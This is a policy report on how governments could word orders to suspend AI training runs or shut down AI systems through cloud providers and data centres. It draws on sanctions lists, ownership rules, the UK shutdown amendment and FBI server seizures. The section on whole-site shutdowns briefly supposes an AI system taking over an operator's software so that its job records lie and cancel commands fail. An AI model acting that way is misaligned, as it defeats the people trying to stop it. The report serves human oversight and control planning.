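Suppose an official orders Provider X to "suspend Company A's dangerous training." Provider X supplies 12,000 of the 24,000 chips in the company's big training run. The provider's engineer looks at the company's account and finds that run, several small fine-tuning jobs and some tests, but cannot tell which are dangerous or whether fine-tuning counts as training. "Suspend" could mean pausing a job, ending it or locking its files.

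A usable version might read as follows, with invented details:

> 1. By 18:00 UTC on 7 December 2026, stop job 7731 on all 12,000 chips it is using in cluster X-East-2. The job runs under customer account A-4410.
> 2. Once the job has stopped, and until this order ends, block all attempts to read, change or delete the files in storage location A-4410/run-7731.
> 3. Until this order ends, do not start new jobs under account A-4410 that together use more than 500 chips.
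> 4. Do not stop any other job that is already running, whether it belongs to Company A or to another customer.
> 5. If a detail in this order does not match your records, call the duty officer on the number below immediately.

The official gives their reasons for thinking the training is dangerous in a separate statement, along with the legal basis for the order and how to appeal. The engineer never has to judge whether the training is dangerous, and a court can review the official's judgement later.

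Paragraphs 2 and 3 achieve what "substantially similar" was meant to achieve. A renamed job cannot resume the run because it cannot read the checkpoint files. If Company A has another copy of the checkpoint, the limit on new jobs stops it from restarting the run at full size under the same account. The limit is crude because it would block a harmless job on 600 chips and allow a dangerous one on 400, but the engineer can apply it without knowing what any job is for.

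The official needs the job number and storage location before writing any of this. The quickest way to get them is probably to ask Provider X, which can look them up without alerting Company A. If there is no time to ask, the order could name "the job using the most chips under Company A's account at 17:00 UTC", provided the official has good reason to think this is the right job.

Company A should receive a different order. The order could forbid the company to continue the run or to start any training from a checkpoint the run produced, "on any machines and under any name". That wording would be too broad for Provider X, which can't trace where a checkpoint came from, but Company A's engineers should be able to.

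Before signing, the official can give two engineers the draft order and a list of Company A's jobs, and ask each to mark separately the jobs they would stop. If their answers differ, the wording needs more work.

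## Naming a company or a customer account

The order drafted for Provider X identified Company A by one account number, A-4410. But a company can hold many accounts, own other companies and trade under several names, so an official who wants to stop all of its work needs a way to cover all of these. Governments have long dealt with this problem in sanctions and export controls through designation, the formal listing of a person, company or thing that then becomes subject to legal restrictions.

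### A hosting company on the US sanctions list

The Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) maintains the main US sanctions list, the Specially Designated Nationals list. On 1 July 2025 OFAC added Aeza Group, a company in St Petersburg that rented out servers. The Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft* describes Aeza's business as "bulletproof hosting", which means renting servers to criminals and helping them avoid detection and withstand police action. Ransomware groups and an online drug market used Aeza.

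OFAC's *Cyber-related Designations; CAATSA* contains the full entry for Aeza Group. It lists the company's name, two street addresses, website, founding date, Russian tax number, business registration number, and a digital currency address on the TRON network. Codes at the end show which sanctions programmes apply. OFAC made separate entries for a British branch, two Russian subsidiaries and four managers, and linked each to Aeza Group. One subsidiary's entry also gives its name in Cyrillic, because a search for the English name could miss Russian records.

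A bank can compare the registration number with its customer files, and a cryptocurrency exchange can block payments to the TRON address. A network operator would get less help, since OFAC did not list the internet addresses of Aeza's servers.

The numbers matter because names are unreliable. On the same day, OFAC changed an older entry from "Shanghai Winsun Imp and Exp Co Ltd" to "Shanghai Winson Imp and Exp Co Ltd". OFAC (2025) described this as an update, but the new entry also has different addresses, a founding date almost 16 years later and a different company code. The first version apparently described another company with nearly the same name. A similar mistake in a suspension order could shut down the wrong customer within the hour.

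Once OFAC lists a company, anyone in the United States who holds its property must freeze and report it. Americans generally may not provide the company with money, goods or services, or otherwise deal with it, though OFAC can license exceptions. An American cloud provider with Aeza as a customer would therefore have had to stop serving it. The listing worked by cutting Aeza off from suppliers, customers and banks, and did not order it to switch anything off. A US appeals court rejected the use of such sanctions against the self-running code of Tornado Cash, a cryptocurrency service, because the sanctions apply to property and the court found that the code was not property.

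OFAC can impose civil penalties on a strict-liability basis, so a provider may have to pay even if it didn't know its customer was on the list. This encourages providers to turn away anyone who resembles a listed company. OFAC has a free search tool that scores how closely a name matches an entry, and users choose the minimum score that prompts a closer look. A low minimum flags many innocent companies, but raising it can cause the search to miss a misspelled name. OFAC's *Sanctions List Search* doesn't recommend a score and warns that a search does not replace proper checks.

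### Companies the list does not name

OFAC could never list every subsidiary by name, so it also applies an ownership test. If blocked persons together own 50% or more of a company, directly or indirectly, that company is blocked too. Aeza shows why OFAC adds the shares together. Three men each owned 33% of the company, so none had half, but any two had 66%. Once OFAC had listed the men, the rule would have blocked Aeza even if OFAC had not listed it by name.

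To see how the rule works along a chain, suppose OFAC lists a foreign company, A. Company A owns part of a holding company, H, which owns part of a laboratory, L.

| Listed owners of H | Owners of L that might count | Is L blocked? |
|---|---|---|
| Company A, 60% | H, 50% | Yes: H is blocked, so its whole 50% counts |
| Company A, 49% | H, 100% | No: H is not blocked, so its shares do not count |
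| Company A, 49%, and another listed company, 1% | H, 100% | Yes: listed companies own half of H |
| Company A, 60% | H, 30%, and another listed company, 20% | Yes: the two blocked owners have half of L |

A provider has to start at the top of the ownership chain and test each link in turn, because a company counts as a blocked person itself if blocked persons own at least half of it. Multiplying the percentages can give the wrong answer. In the top row, it gives Company A only a 30% interest in L, yet L is blocked. When Company A owns 49% of H and H owns all of L, L is not blocked, even though Company A has a larger financial interest in L than in the top row.

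A listed owner could get around this threshold by selling just enough shares to fall below half. OFAC has responded by looking at who really benefits. *The 50% Rule Is Dead; Long Live the 50% Rule*, an analysis by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes three cases from 2025. In the largest, OFAC fined GVA Capital, a San Francisco venture capital firm, about $216 million for managing investments for Suleiman Kerimov, a sanctioned Russian oligarch. GVA had a legal opinion that the investing company was not blocked, because no blocked person owned half of it. OFAC rejected this defence because GVA's managers knew from their own dealings that Kerimov still had an interest. Another firm, IPI Partners, settled for about $11.5 million even though it had written assurances that the investor was not acting for anyone under sanctions.

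OFAC's March 2026 guidance on such arrangements describes warning signs, including a transfer of property close to the date of a listing, a blocked person who stays involved in running the property, and evasive answers to questions. A cloud provider might see similar signs if a new customer appeared the day after Company A's listing, asked for the same number of chips and named the same engineers.

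These signs could help an investigator with months to work on a case. A provider with one hour to obey an order can apply the ownership test only if it already has the ownership records, and it has almost no chance of discovering a concealed owner.

### The Entity List

The Commerce Department has its own list, the Entity List, which BIS maintains. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, in May 2019. The entry gives Huawei's name, aliases and address in Shenzhen. It requires a licence for all items subject to US export rules, and BIS initially presumed that it would refuse licence applications. Entity List entries usually lack the tax and registration numbers that OFAC provides, which makes similar companies harder to tell apart.

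| | Treasury's sanctions list | Commerce's Entity List |
|---|---|---|
| What needs permission | Almost any dealing with the listed company, including services | Sending it goods, software or technology subject to US export rules |
| Who must obey | Americans, and anyone whose dealing takes place in or passes through the United States | Anyone, in any country, who sends it such items |
| Must a cloud provider cut the company off? | Yes, if the provider is American | Probably not, if the company only uses the machines remotely |

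The last row follows from BIS's long-standing view that remote use of software is generally not an export. If BIS put Company A on the Entity List, chip sellers would need a licence to supply it, but the three providers could probably keep renting it the 24,000 chips it already uses. The listing would slow Company A's next training run but might not affect the current one.

When BIS listed Huawei, it also listed 68 affiliates outside the United States, because the Entity List did not automatically cover subsidiaries. In September 2025 BIS adopted the Affiliates Rule, an ownership test much like the Treasury's. Under the rule, a company would face the same restrictions if one or more listed entities together owned at least half of it, directly or indirectly (BIS, 2025). BIS suspended the rule for a year from 10 November 2025, then extended the suspension until 10 January 2027 (BIS, *Extension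 of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026). The rule will return after that unless BIS acts again.

The suspended rule requires an exporter to get a licence before going ahead if it knows a customer has a listed owner but cannot find out how large the owner's share is, according to the law blog International Trade Insights (2025). A suspension order could also specify what a provider should do when it can't establish a customer's ownership.

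In November 2026 BIS also began to restrict cloud customers by where they are based, without naming them, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the data centre will provide "significant" computing to companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip capacity. That is roughly 760 Nvidia H100 chips, at about 15,800 units each.

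BIS controls the chips that the data centre needs, and so seems to have avoided the dispute over whether remote use is an export. A Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese parent falls under the rule even if nobody has ever listed it. However, data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to get a licence, which is much too long for an emergency, and the penalty for failing to get one is a threat of "future export restrictions".

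Neither the Entity List nor OFAC's sanctions list is much use against an American developer. The law behind the Entity List provides for a list of foreign persons, and OFAC sanctioned Aeza under an executive order on cyber threats from outside the United States. Commerce instead used an "is informed" letter to restrict Anthropic's models in June 2026.

### Aeza after the listing

OFAC listed Aeza's British branch, which leased internet addresses to criminals, on the same day as the parent. Aeza still continued to operate. On 20 July, 19 days after the listing, Silent Push, a security company that tracks which networks control which internet addresses, saw blocks of Aeza's addresses begin to move to a network belonging to the British company Hypercore.

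The US Treasury imposed sanctions on Hypercore on 19 November, four months after the move began. Cybersecurity Dive reported that Aeza had used the company as a new front. The Treasury also sanctioned Aeza's new director, another employee and sister companies in Serbia and Uzbekistan. The United Kingdom had worked with the Treasury on the July action but did not sanction Aeza Group itself until 19 November.

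Some of Aeza's internet addresses moved to Hypercore, so a network operator could have used them to follow Aeza after its company name had become useless. A list of addresses would soon have gone out of date too, because a host can lease new ones. An order could include both the company's registration number and its current addresses, and require network operators to report any address that moves.

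Governments have continued to sanction hosts and similar businesses. In February 2025 Britain sanctioned the Russian host Zservers and its British front company, XHost, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). In July 2026 the United States sanctioned First VPN Service, which sold ransomware groups a way to hide their location, according to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Malware and Infrastructure Providers Supporting Ransomware Attacks Against Americans*. These sanctions make it harder for such companies to get paid and to buy services in the West. Similar sanctions would probably disrupt a large AI developer more than Aeza, because thousands of advanced chips are much harder to replace than ordinary servers.

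### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The US government has also designated an American AI developer, though under procurement law. In February 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating over how the military could use Claude. The law firm Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026) reports that they disagreed mainly about mass domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons. After Anthropic let a deadline pass, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced on social media that military contractors could no longer conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic". President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology.

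Taken literally, Hegseth's post would have stopped much of Anthropic's computing. Amazon and Google rent machines to Anthropic and also sell to the military, so each would have had to choose between the two customers.

The formal designation was narrower in law, although Mayer Brown (2026) reports that the Pentagon's letters, dated 3 March, covered all Anthropic affiliates, products and services. The letters relied on two procurement laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. These laws let the Pentagon exclude a supplier's products from its own purchases and from what contractors provide to it. They do not give it general power over a contractor's other business, or over what Anthropic does with its own machines.

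Anthropic therefore continued to train and sell models. It released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June while still under designation, and Commerce needed a separate order three days later to restrict the model. The designation also had effects beyond its legal scope. According to Mayer Brown, several federal agencies, including civilian ones, began dropping Anthropic's products right after the announcements and before the formal letters.

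Anthropic sued in two courts because the designation rested on two laws, and the courts disagreed. In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation under § 3252 on 26 March. In August the California court found it was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to the law firm HSF Kramer. In Washington, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit considered the designation under the 2018 Act. On 8 April it refused to block the designation while the case was pending, as the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) reported. It upheld the designation on 25 September in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), with one of the three judges dissenting.

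The government had argued that the California ruling did not affect the other case. MLex's *US government says Anthropic's court win doesn't overturn risk designation* (2026) quotes government lawyers calling the two designations "distinct agency actions". A contractor that had heard only about Anthropic's California win might have wrongly concluded that it could use Claude in its military work again. A suspension order that rests on two laws should state which restrictions depend on which law, so that a provider knows what still applies if a court strikes one down.

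*D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade association CCIA, argues that the appeals court's ruling widens what counts as a supply-chain risk and leaves contractors uncertain. The designation does look broad for a dispute over two uses of one product. The government argued, and the majority accepted, that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. That concern could apply to every Claude model the military uses, but it is a weaker reason to exclude any Anthropic product that the company could not alter after delivery.

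Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Morse (2026) expects the court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

The Pentagon was also slow to deliver its documents. Anthropic (2026) told the appeals court that it received one determination, dated 3 March, on 19 March. A 16-day delay may be tolerable in procurement, but it would make a suspension order useless.

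### What a cloud account covers

An order to a provider can name a customer's account instead of the company. Providers already know how to cut off an account, and naming one seems more precise, but "account" can mean several things.

A large customer usually groups everything it runs with a provider under one top-level organisation. The organisation contains smaller units for separate teams or products, which AWS calls accounts, Google Cloud calls projects, and Microsoft Azure calls subscriptions. Each unit has its own identification number, and often its own administrators and limits on how many machines it can use.

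Some customers have no direct relationship with the provider. They may buy through a reseller, which contracts with the provider and bills its customers itself. Or they may use a managed service, in which another company runs the software and rents the machines. In either case, the provider may see only the name of the reseller or service company.

| What the order names | What it stops | What it misses |
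|---|---|---|
| Company A's organisation | Everything Company A runs there, dangerous or not | Work under another contract or company name |
| One sub-account or project | Everything in that unit | The same job, restarted in another unit |
| A reseller's account | The work of all the reseller's customers | Anything Company A buys directly |
| Company A's login to a managed service | Company A's use of that service | Machines that Company A rents elsewhere |

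The order drafted for Provider X had a gap of this kind. It limited new jobs under account A-4410 to 500 chips in total, but Company A could have started a job under another account in its organisation. Repeating the limit for each account would not be enough, because ten accounts with 500 chips each would give Company A 5,000. The limit should cover all the accounts together:

> 3. Until this order ends, do not start new jobs that together use more than 500 chips across all accounts in Company A's organisation. Count any other account if your records show that Company A, or a company it owns at least half of, pays for it.
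> 3a. If you know that Company A owns part of a customer but not how much, hold any new job of more than 500 chips from that customer and call the duty officer.

This version requires Provider X to check only records it already has. Company A could still get around the order by using a front company that doesn't appear in those records, so Company A's own order should forbid it from continuing the run through anyone else.

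### Executive Order 13984 and customer checks

A provider can apply an order to all of a customer's accounts only if it knows who its customers are. To help with this, Trump's *Executive Order 13984* (2021) told Commerce to propose rules requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers. It also provided for what Steptoe describes as "special measures", restrictions on foreign people or countries that Commerce finds to be using American clouds for malicious cyber activity.

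The special measures are probably the closest thing in US law to a general order against cloud accounts. After consulting other departments, as it must, Commerce could forbid American providers to open or maintain accounts for a named foreign person, or set conditions on those accounts. The measures do not cover American customers, so they could not be used against a US developer.

The Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* (January 2024) would require American providers to keep records on accounts in which foreign persons have an interest, verify who those persons are, and require their foreign resellers to do the same. The proposal also included procedures for special measures and a duty to report large AI training runs.

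Commerce does not appear to have issued a final rule by December 2026. The part of the proposal covering reports on AI training relied on a second executive order, 14110, which Trump revoked in January 2025. Executive Order 13984 remains in force, but American providers still have no general duty under it to verify foreign customers' identities.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), which represents businesses, argued that identity checks are costly, especially for small companies, and do little to reduce abuse at scale. It wanted the government to revise or rescind the order. The objection is strongest for small accounts, since a criminal who needs one server for a day can use a stolen identity. It is weaker for customers training large models, because few customers rent thousands of chips, their contracts are valuable, and the provider normally negotiates with them in person. Checking only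 those customers would cost much less and still give officials most of the information they need for a suspension order.

### When an account order stops too much or too little

Suppose Company A also sells a patient-records service to a hospital and runs it on 40 chips under account A-4410. An order to suspend the account would stop these 40 chips as well as the 12,000 in the training run. The hospital's service uses about a third of one percent of the account's chips, but without it doctors might be unable to see which drugs a patient is allergic to. Many providers also block access to stored files when they suspend an account, so the hospital might not be able to copy its records to another service.

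An order to stop job 7731 avoids this, because the hospital's service is a different job. If the official has to suspend the whole account, perhaps because nobody can identify the job in time, the order can exempt the hospital's service by name. But the official must first know that the service exists. Provider X may know only that a small job has been running for two years, so the quickest source is probably Company A, if officials can risk warning it.

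A full sanctions listing would cause the hospital more trouble. If OFAC listed Company A, an American hospital could not pay it or receive its services, even if they ran on another provider's machines. OFAC could solve this with a general licence, which allows a whole category of dealings without separate applications. It would have to issue the licence with the listing, or the hospital would lose access to its records until the licence arrived.

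Account orders can also stop too little computing. If Company A rents 2,000 chips through a reseller, Provider X might find only the reseller's name in its records. Suspending the reseller's account would also cut off the reseller's other customers. It would be better to send the reseller its own order, or to require Provider X to pass the order on and confirm that the reseller has acted.

A front company is harder to deal with. Hypercore began taking over Aeza's addresses within three weeks, and a developer could move faster if, months before the order, it had set up a company in an employee's name, rented chips through it and stored a checkpoint there. The 50 percent rule would not cover that company if no listed person owned it on paper. OFAC might prove the connection later and impose a large fine, but by then the training run could be over.

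A developer that owns its chips may have no cloud account. Sanctions could still prevent Americans from selling it spare parts, network connections or electricity, but the machines would keep running until something they depended on ran out. To stop them the same day, the government would have to send its order to the developer or to whoever operates the building.

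## Naming a data centre or a cluster

A government that cannot stop a developer through its cloud account can instead name the machines in its order. The order goes to the data centre's operator, and it can work whether the developer rents its chips, owns them or uses a front company. The operator needs to know exactly which machines the order covers and have a way to stop them. In 2026, members of both houses of the UK Parliament tried to give ministers this kind of power.

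### The UK shutdown amendment

Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed the power as an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates Britain's rules for protecting the computer systems behind essential services. He was concerned about AI-driven cyberattacks and the development of superintelligent AI in British data centres. According to Parallel Parliament's *Preparedness for National Emergencies Debate* (2026), he told MPs on 2 June that there was "no big red button" to shut down a dangerous site.

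His amendment, new clause 12 (NC12), is set out in UK Parliament's *“Last-resort” powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026). It would have allowed regulations that let a minister direct the shutdown of "data centres" or "AI systems used or deployed by a data centre". It used the bill's own definition of "data centre". Its definition of an AI system was broad enough to include an email spam filter, but "used or deployed" narrowed this to systems available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services.

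The minister could act only in an emergency, which meant having reasonable grounds to believe three things:

- There was a security or operational compromise of a relevant computer system or network.
- An AI system "used or deployed by a data centre" had caused the compromise or contributed to it.
- The compromise posed a catastrophic risk, meaning a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services, serious damage to national security, or severe, large-scale harm to human life.

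Operators of data centres that train or run AI would have had to install the equipment needed to obey a shutdown direction, give ministers a secure channel and hold regular emergency exercises. After a shutdown, they could not have resumed until they had reported on the incident and acted to prevent another. If officials reasonably believed an operator was breaking these rules, they could have closed its premises or turned off its systems themselves. They would then have had to give the operator written notice and tell it of its right to go to the High Court. The court could have confirmed, changed or cancelled the requirements, or ordered compensation. The minister would also have had to report any shutdown direction to Parliament within seven days.

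### Gaps in the wording

NC12 fits cyberattacks better than it fits superintelligent AI. A model that is still in training, or that only the developer's staff can use, is not available to the public or to essential services, so a minister could not have named it as an AI system "used or deployed by a data centre". The minister could not have shut down the whole data centre either, because the emergency test required an AI system that was available in one of those ways to have caused the compromise.

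The test also required that a compromise already exist. Sobel had said the government could act where there was "sufficient evidence that things will go wrong", but the clause did not clearly allow action on that basis.

In the main Commons debate, Sobel said that any operator served with a direction would have an immediate right to apply to the High Court (Hansard, 2026). But the clause attached that right only to the powers officials would use against a suspected offender. An operator that obeyed a direction at once might have had to rely on ordinary judicial review, which rarely leads to compensation. The new criminal offence covered operators that failed to install equipment or hold exercises, but not those that refused to shut down. The later regulations could perhaps have fixed both problems.

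Sobel expected the costs to be small and to fall on a few data centres. That seems optimistic, since the duties applied to any data centre used to train or run AI, which probably now includes most large cloud sites.

### The government's reply

The Commons debated NC12 on 16 June, four days after the US order against the two Claude models. Sobel did not push NC12 to a vote. MPs voted on three other amendments and then passed the bill without voting on it as a whole, as Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) records.

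The minister replied that the bill already allowed the government to direct a regulated organisation if an actual or threatened compromise of its systems created a national security risk. Hansard quotes him as saying that this could "require an entity to cease using and isolate an AI model".

This power is wider than NC12 in one way, because a threat is enough. But it is designed to protect the organisation that receives the direction. A minister could tell a water company to disconnect a model that endangered its systems, and the model would keep running for everyone else. The bill also regulates large data centres, so a minister could perhaps direct one to switch off a customer's machines. It is unclear whether the minister could do this if the customer was attacking someone else and the data centre's own systems were working normally.

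The government later proposed a further power to stop organisations using a particular supplier's goods or services. Under the UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be Moved in Grand Committee* (2026), each direction would have to specify the recipient, the supplier, the goods or services, the time it takes effect and a reasonable period for each required action. It would also have to give reasons, unless that would harm national security. These requirements are a useful checklist for a suspension order, and NC12 had nothing like them. The power would still apply only to the supplier's customers, not to its machines.

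In the House of Lords, Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron proposed a revised shutdown clause, printed in the UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026).

| | Commons version (NC12) | Lords version |
|---|---|---|
| AI systems a minister could shut down | Those "used or deployed by a data centre" | Those "deployed on a substantial scale" |
| AI systems that could cause an emergency | The same ones | Any operating from a data centre or deployed on a substantial scale |
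| Who must install equipment and hold exercises | Data-centre operators | Data-centre operators and companies that deploy AI on a substantial scale |
| Maximum penalty for breaking those duties | Not stated | Two years in prison, a fine, or both |

The change in the second row would have let a minister shut down a site because of a model that only the developer's staff used. It is less clear that a half-trained model counts as an AI system "operating" from a data centre. Because of a numbering mistake in the new version, the duty to give an operator written notice referred to the paragraph on prison sentences instead of the one on closing premises.

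*UK Government rejects call for 'kill switch' to stop attack* (Lloyd, 2026) reports that on 11 September the Cabinet Office rejected a call for an AI kill switch, saying that the UK "cannot simply turn AI off". This is true of a model running in Virginia, which an order to a British data centre would not affect. *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security* (Kelly, 2026) also identifies dependence on foreign technology as the other half of the problem. But being unable to stop models abroad is a weak reason to reject a power over British sites, because a minister might still want to stop a copy that was attacking hospitals from a building in Slough.

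On 19 October the government tabled its own amendment. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* says the amendment is meant to help the government learn how AI-related security incidents occur and prevent repeats, with secondary legislation and a consultation to follow. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, sees it as giving the government broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Neither article describes a power to shut anything down, but inspections could help officials learn what to name in a later order. The bill was still before Parliament in late October.

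### Ways to describe the machines

A street address is the simplest way to identify the target, and police and electricity companies can use it too. But several companies may share one site, as they do at Abilene, and a cluster may extend across several buildings.

The UK bill regulates data centres with a rated IT load (the power available for computing equipment) of at least 1 megawatt, or 10 megawatts if a company runs the site only for itself. The minister Kanishka Narayan told a committee of MPs that capacity was a proxy for how essential a site is, according to Parallel Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill (Third sitting) Debate* (2026). He added that the bill's rules on critical suppliers would partly cover smaller sites that essential services depend on. Kidron wanted the regulator Ofcom to be able to add any site where an incident would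 seriously affect the economy or society.

Officials can check a site's power supply fairly easily, but they can't tell from it what machines the site runs. Nvidia rates a server with eight H100 chips at up to 10.2 kilowatts, so 1 megawatt could run either nearly 800 of these chips or a bank's ordinary servers.

A chip count is closer to what matters for AI, though chips differ greatly in speed. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, since revoked, dealt with this by counting operations per second. It required companies to report any computing cluster that met three conditions:

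- The machines were in a single data centre.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them.
- Together they had a theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so the threshold was about 100,000 of these chips. The chip is twice as fast on 8-bit numbers, so 50,000 would be enough. The executive order didn't specify which number format to use, so a company with 70,000 chips could have argued that it had nothing to report.

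The definition included a network condition because chips that train one model together must constantly exchange results, which requires fast connections. This condition distinguished a cluster from computers that were merely in the same building. But the definition also counted machines connected only through other machines, which in a modern cloud data centre could include almost everything there.

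Thresholds like these suit general rules, including proposed international limits on training, because rule-makers can't list every future site, but they are a poor way to identify the target of a suspension order. If Company A uses H100s, its 12,000 chips at Provider X come to about an eighth of the Biden threshold, and even all 24,000 would fall well short.

An order concerns machines that already exist, so it can list them by building, room and rack (a cabinet that holds several computers). The provider's name for the cluster, such as X-East-2, is also useful, but the provider could rename the cluster or add machines to it. Officials will struggle to get a rack list during an emergency unless they already know who runs the site. Barnett and colleagues list gathering AI chips in a few registered data centres as one of the measures that would make a halt easier.

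### Four levels at which to stop a machine

How quickly and precisely an operator can stop its machines depends on what it has prepared.

| Level | What the operator does | What keeps running | What must be in place beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Job scheduler | Cancels the job | Every other job | Administrator access that the customer can't remove, and a way to block restarts |
| Network | Cuts the cluster's outside connections | Computing inside the cluster | A map of the connections, and a separate network for controlling the machines |
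| Racks | Switches off chosen machines | Other racks, including those that only store files | An up-to-date list of what each rack does, and remote power switches or staff on site |
| Building power | Cuts the main and backup supplies | Nothing | Trained staff, and a tested way to keep the generators from starting |

The most precise way to stop a job is through the job scheduler, the software that assigns work to machines. This may also allow time to save a checkpoint. However, a customer that rents whole machines often runs its own scheduler, which the provider can't use, so the provider has to act on the network or the racks instead.

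Cutting a cluster's outside connections quickly ends an attack on other systems and keeps anyone from copying the weights out over the network. But it may not affect a training run, which can continue for days on data already inside the cluster. Cutting the connections between the machines would stop a large run, because the chips could no longer exchange results.

Switching off racks stops everything on them and loses any work since the last checkpoint. The cooling should stay on for a while afterwards so that the equipment doesn't overheat.

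Data centres have batteries and diesel generators to keep them running through a power cut. If a government told only the electricity company to disconnect the site, the machines might run for another day or more on stored fuel. So the order has to go to the operator, who can also shut off the backup supply.

NC12 required "technical infrastructure" without specifying any of these levels. Many sites already have an emergency power switch, so Sobel's claim of low costs is plausible if ministers only wanted to turn off whole buildings. Keeping an accurate record of which customer uses which rack, however, takes continual work. Regular exercises would help, since an operator may not discover that its rack list is out of date until someone tries to use it.

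### When to stop the whole site

A whole-site order also stops the work of every co-tenant, so an official should normally prefer something narrower. A whole-site order is the right choice when nobody can tell which job is at fault and waiting to find out would be more dangerous than the shutdown. It may also be necessary when an attacker, or the AI system itself, has taken over the operator's software. The software's list of jobs could then be false, and its command to cancel a job might do nothing. The choice is easier if the target uses the whole site, because no co-tenants are harmed.

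Suppose an attack on several hospitals is coming from Provider X's cluster X-East-2, and someone has erased the job records. An order could start with the whole cluster and narrow as soon as the engineers know more:

> 1. Immediately disconnect all the racks listed below, which make up cluster X-East-2, from every network outside the building.
> 2. Try to find the job carrying out the attack. If you find it within 30 minutes, stop it, block it from restarting and reconnect the other jobs.
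> 3. If you have not found it by then, switch off every listed rack that contains AI chips. Leave the cooling and the storage racks on.
> 4. Do not disconnect or switch off anything else in the building.

The first step stops the attack on the hospitals without erasing the machines' data, so the engineers have half an hour to look for the job. Keeping the storage racks on protects customers' files and preserves evidence. If the attacker might also control the remote power switches, the third step should require staff to turn the racks off by hand.

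If the danger were a training run instead, disconnecting the cluster would achieve little, so the order should skip that step and require the racks to be switched off.

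## Protecting other customers on the same infrastructure

The target of a suspension order often shares a rack with other customers, because data centres rely on multi-tenancy, which means running several customers' work on the same infrastructure. Switching off the rack could harm those customers, a risk that doesn't arise when the target is its only user. Police, courts and companies have cut off shared servers and domain names while pursuing criminals, and those cases give some idea of how a suspension order could affect co-tenants.

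### What customers share in an AI data centre

A developer training a large model usually rents whole machines, because another customer's work on them would slow the training. Under a big contract, the developer may also have exclusive use of the fast network between those machines. Smaller customers share more of the hardware. A provider can divide a server with eight AI chips among eight customers, and some Nvidia chips can each serve up to seven customers at once.

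Storage is harder to separate because a customer with its own machines may still keep its files on a system that serves many others. Scott Gode, an executive at a company that managed Microsoft services, said in CIO's *When the FBI Raids a Data Center* that even a dedicated machine depends on "tons of shared components", such as the caching devices that speed up access to files.

Customers of a ready-made model share the most infrastructure. The provider's software collects requests from different customers into a batch, and one copy of the model processes them together. A customer using the model to attack a hospital therefore has no chips of its own to switch off. Turning off the machine that handled its last request would interrupt the other customers in the batch, and the attacker's next request would go to another copy. To stop the attacker, the provider has to cancel its access key,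 the secret code that identifies a customer's requests.

| What customers may share | How to stop one customer without harming the others |
|---|---|
| A server or a single chip | End that customer's job, and leave the machine on |
| A storage system | Block access to that customer's files |
| Network switches and outside connections | Block that customer's traffic, and leave the switch on |
| Power and cooling for a rack | Move the others first, or stop the customer's job instead |
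| A copy of a model that serves many customers | Cancel that customer's access key |

A large training run is therefore among the easier workloads to stop without disrupting other customers, as long as the order names the job or its machines. Other customers are at greater risk when an order names something that several of them depend on.

### Two FBI raids on shared servers

In April 2009, FBI agents investigating a telephone fraud took equipment from Core IP Networks, a small hosting company in Dallas. According to CIO, the search warrant named a specific cabinet, "Cabinet 24.02.900", but dozens of other businesses reportedly had their websites or data in it. One of them, Liquid Motors, which managed inventory for car dealers, lost all its servers and backup tapes and could not operate.

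According to Data Center Knowledge, Core IP's owner said that the FBI had taken everything in his data centre and that he had 50 customers. Three weeks earlier, the FBI had raided another Dallas company, Crydon, whose owner said he housed equipment for more than 300 customers. An FBI spokesman said the machines were interconnected, so evidence about one company might be on another's equipment. An agent wrote in an affidavit that a thorough search required a laboratory.

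Those are reasons for collecting evidence broadly. They don't apply well to a suspension order, since an official who only wants to stop a job doesn't need to search other customers' disks.

The FBI also had a reason not to rely on Core IP for help. James Aquilina, a former federal prosecutor, told CIO that investigators usually work with a hosting company to narrow a search, but here the company was itself a suspect. A jury later convicted its owner, Matthew Simpson, of fraud conspiracy and of obstructing justice by deleting his messages with a co-conspirator after agents had searched that man's home and offices. Judge Graves upheld both convictions in *United States v. Simpson* (2014). A government would have a similar problem if it suspected a provider of helping a developer evade an order.

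In the second raid, at 1:15 am on 21 June 2011, agents entered a data centre in Reston, Virginia, where the Swiss company DigitalOne kept servers. In *F.B.I. Seizes Web Servers, Knocking Sites Offline*, Kopytoff (2011) reported that, according to DigitalOne's chief executive, the company had supplied everything needed to find the servers behind one internet address, but the agents took whole enclosures, perhaps because they thought "one enclosure is = to one server".

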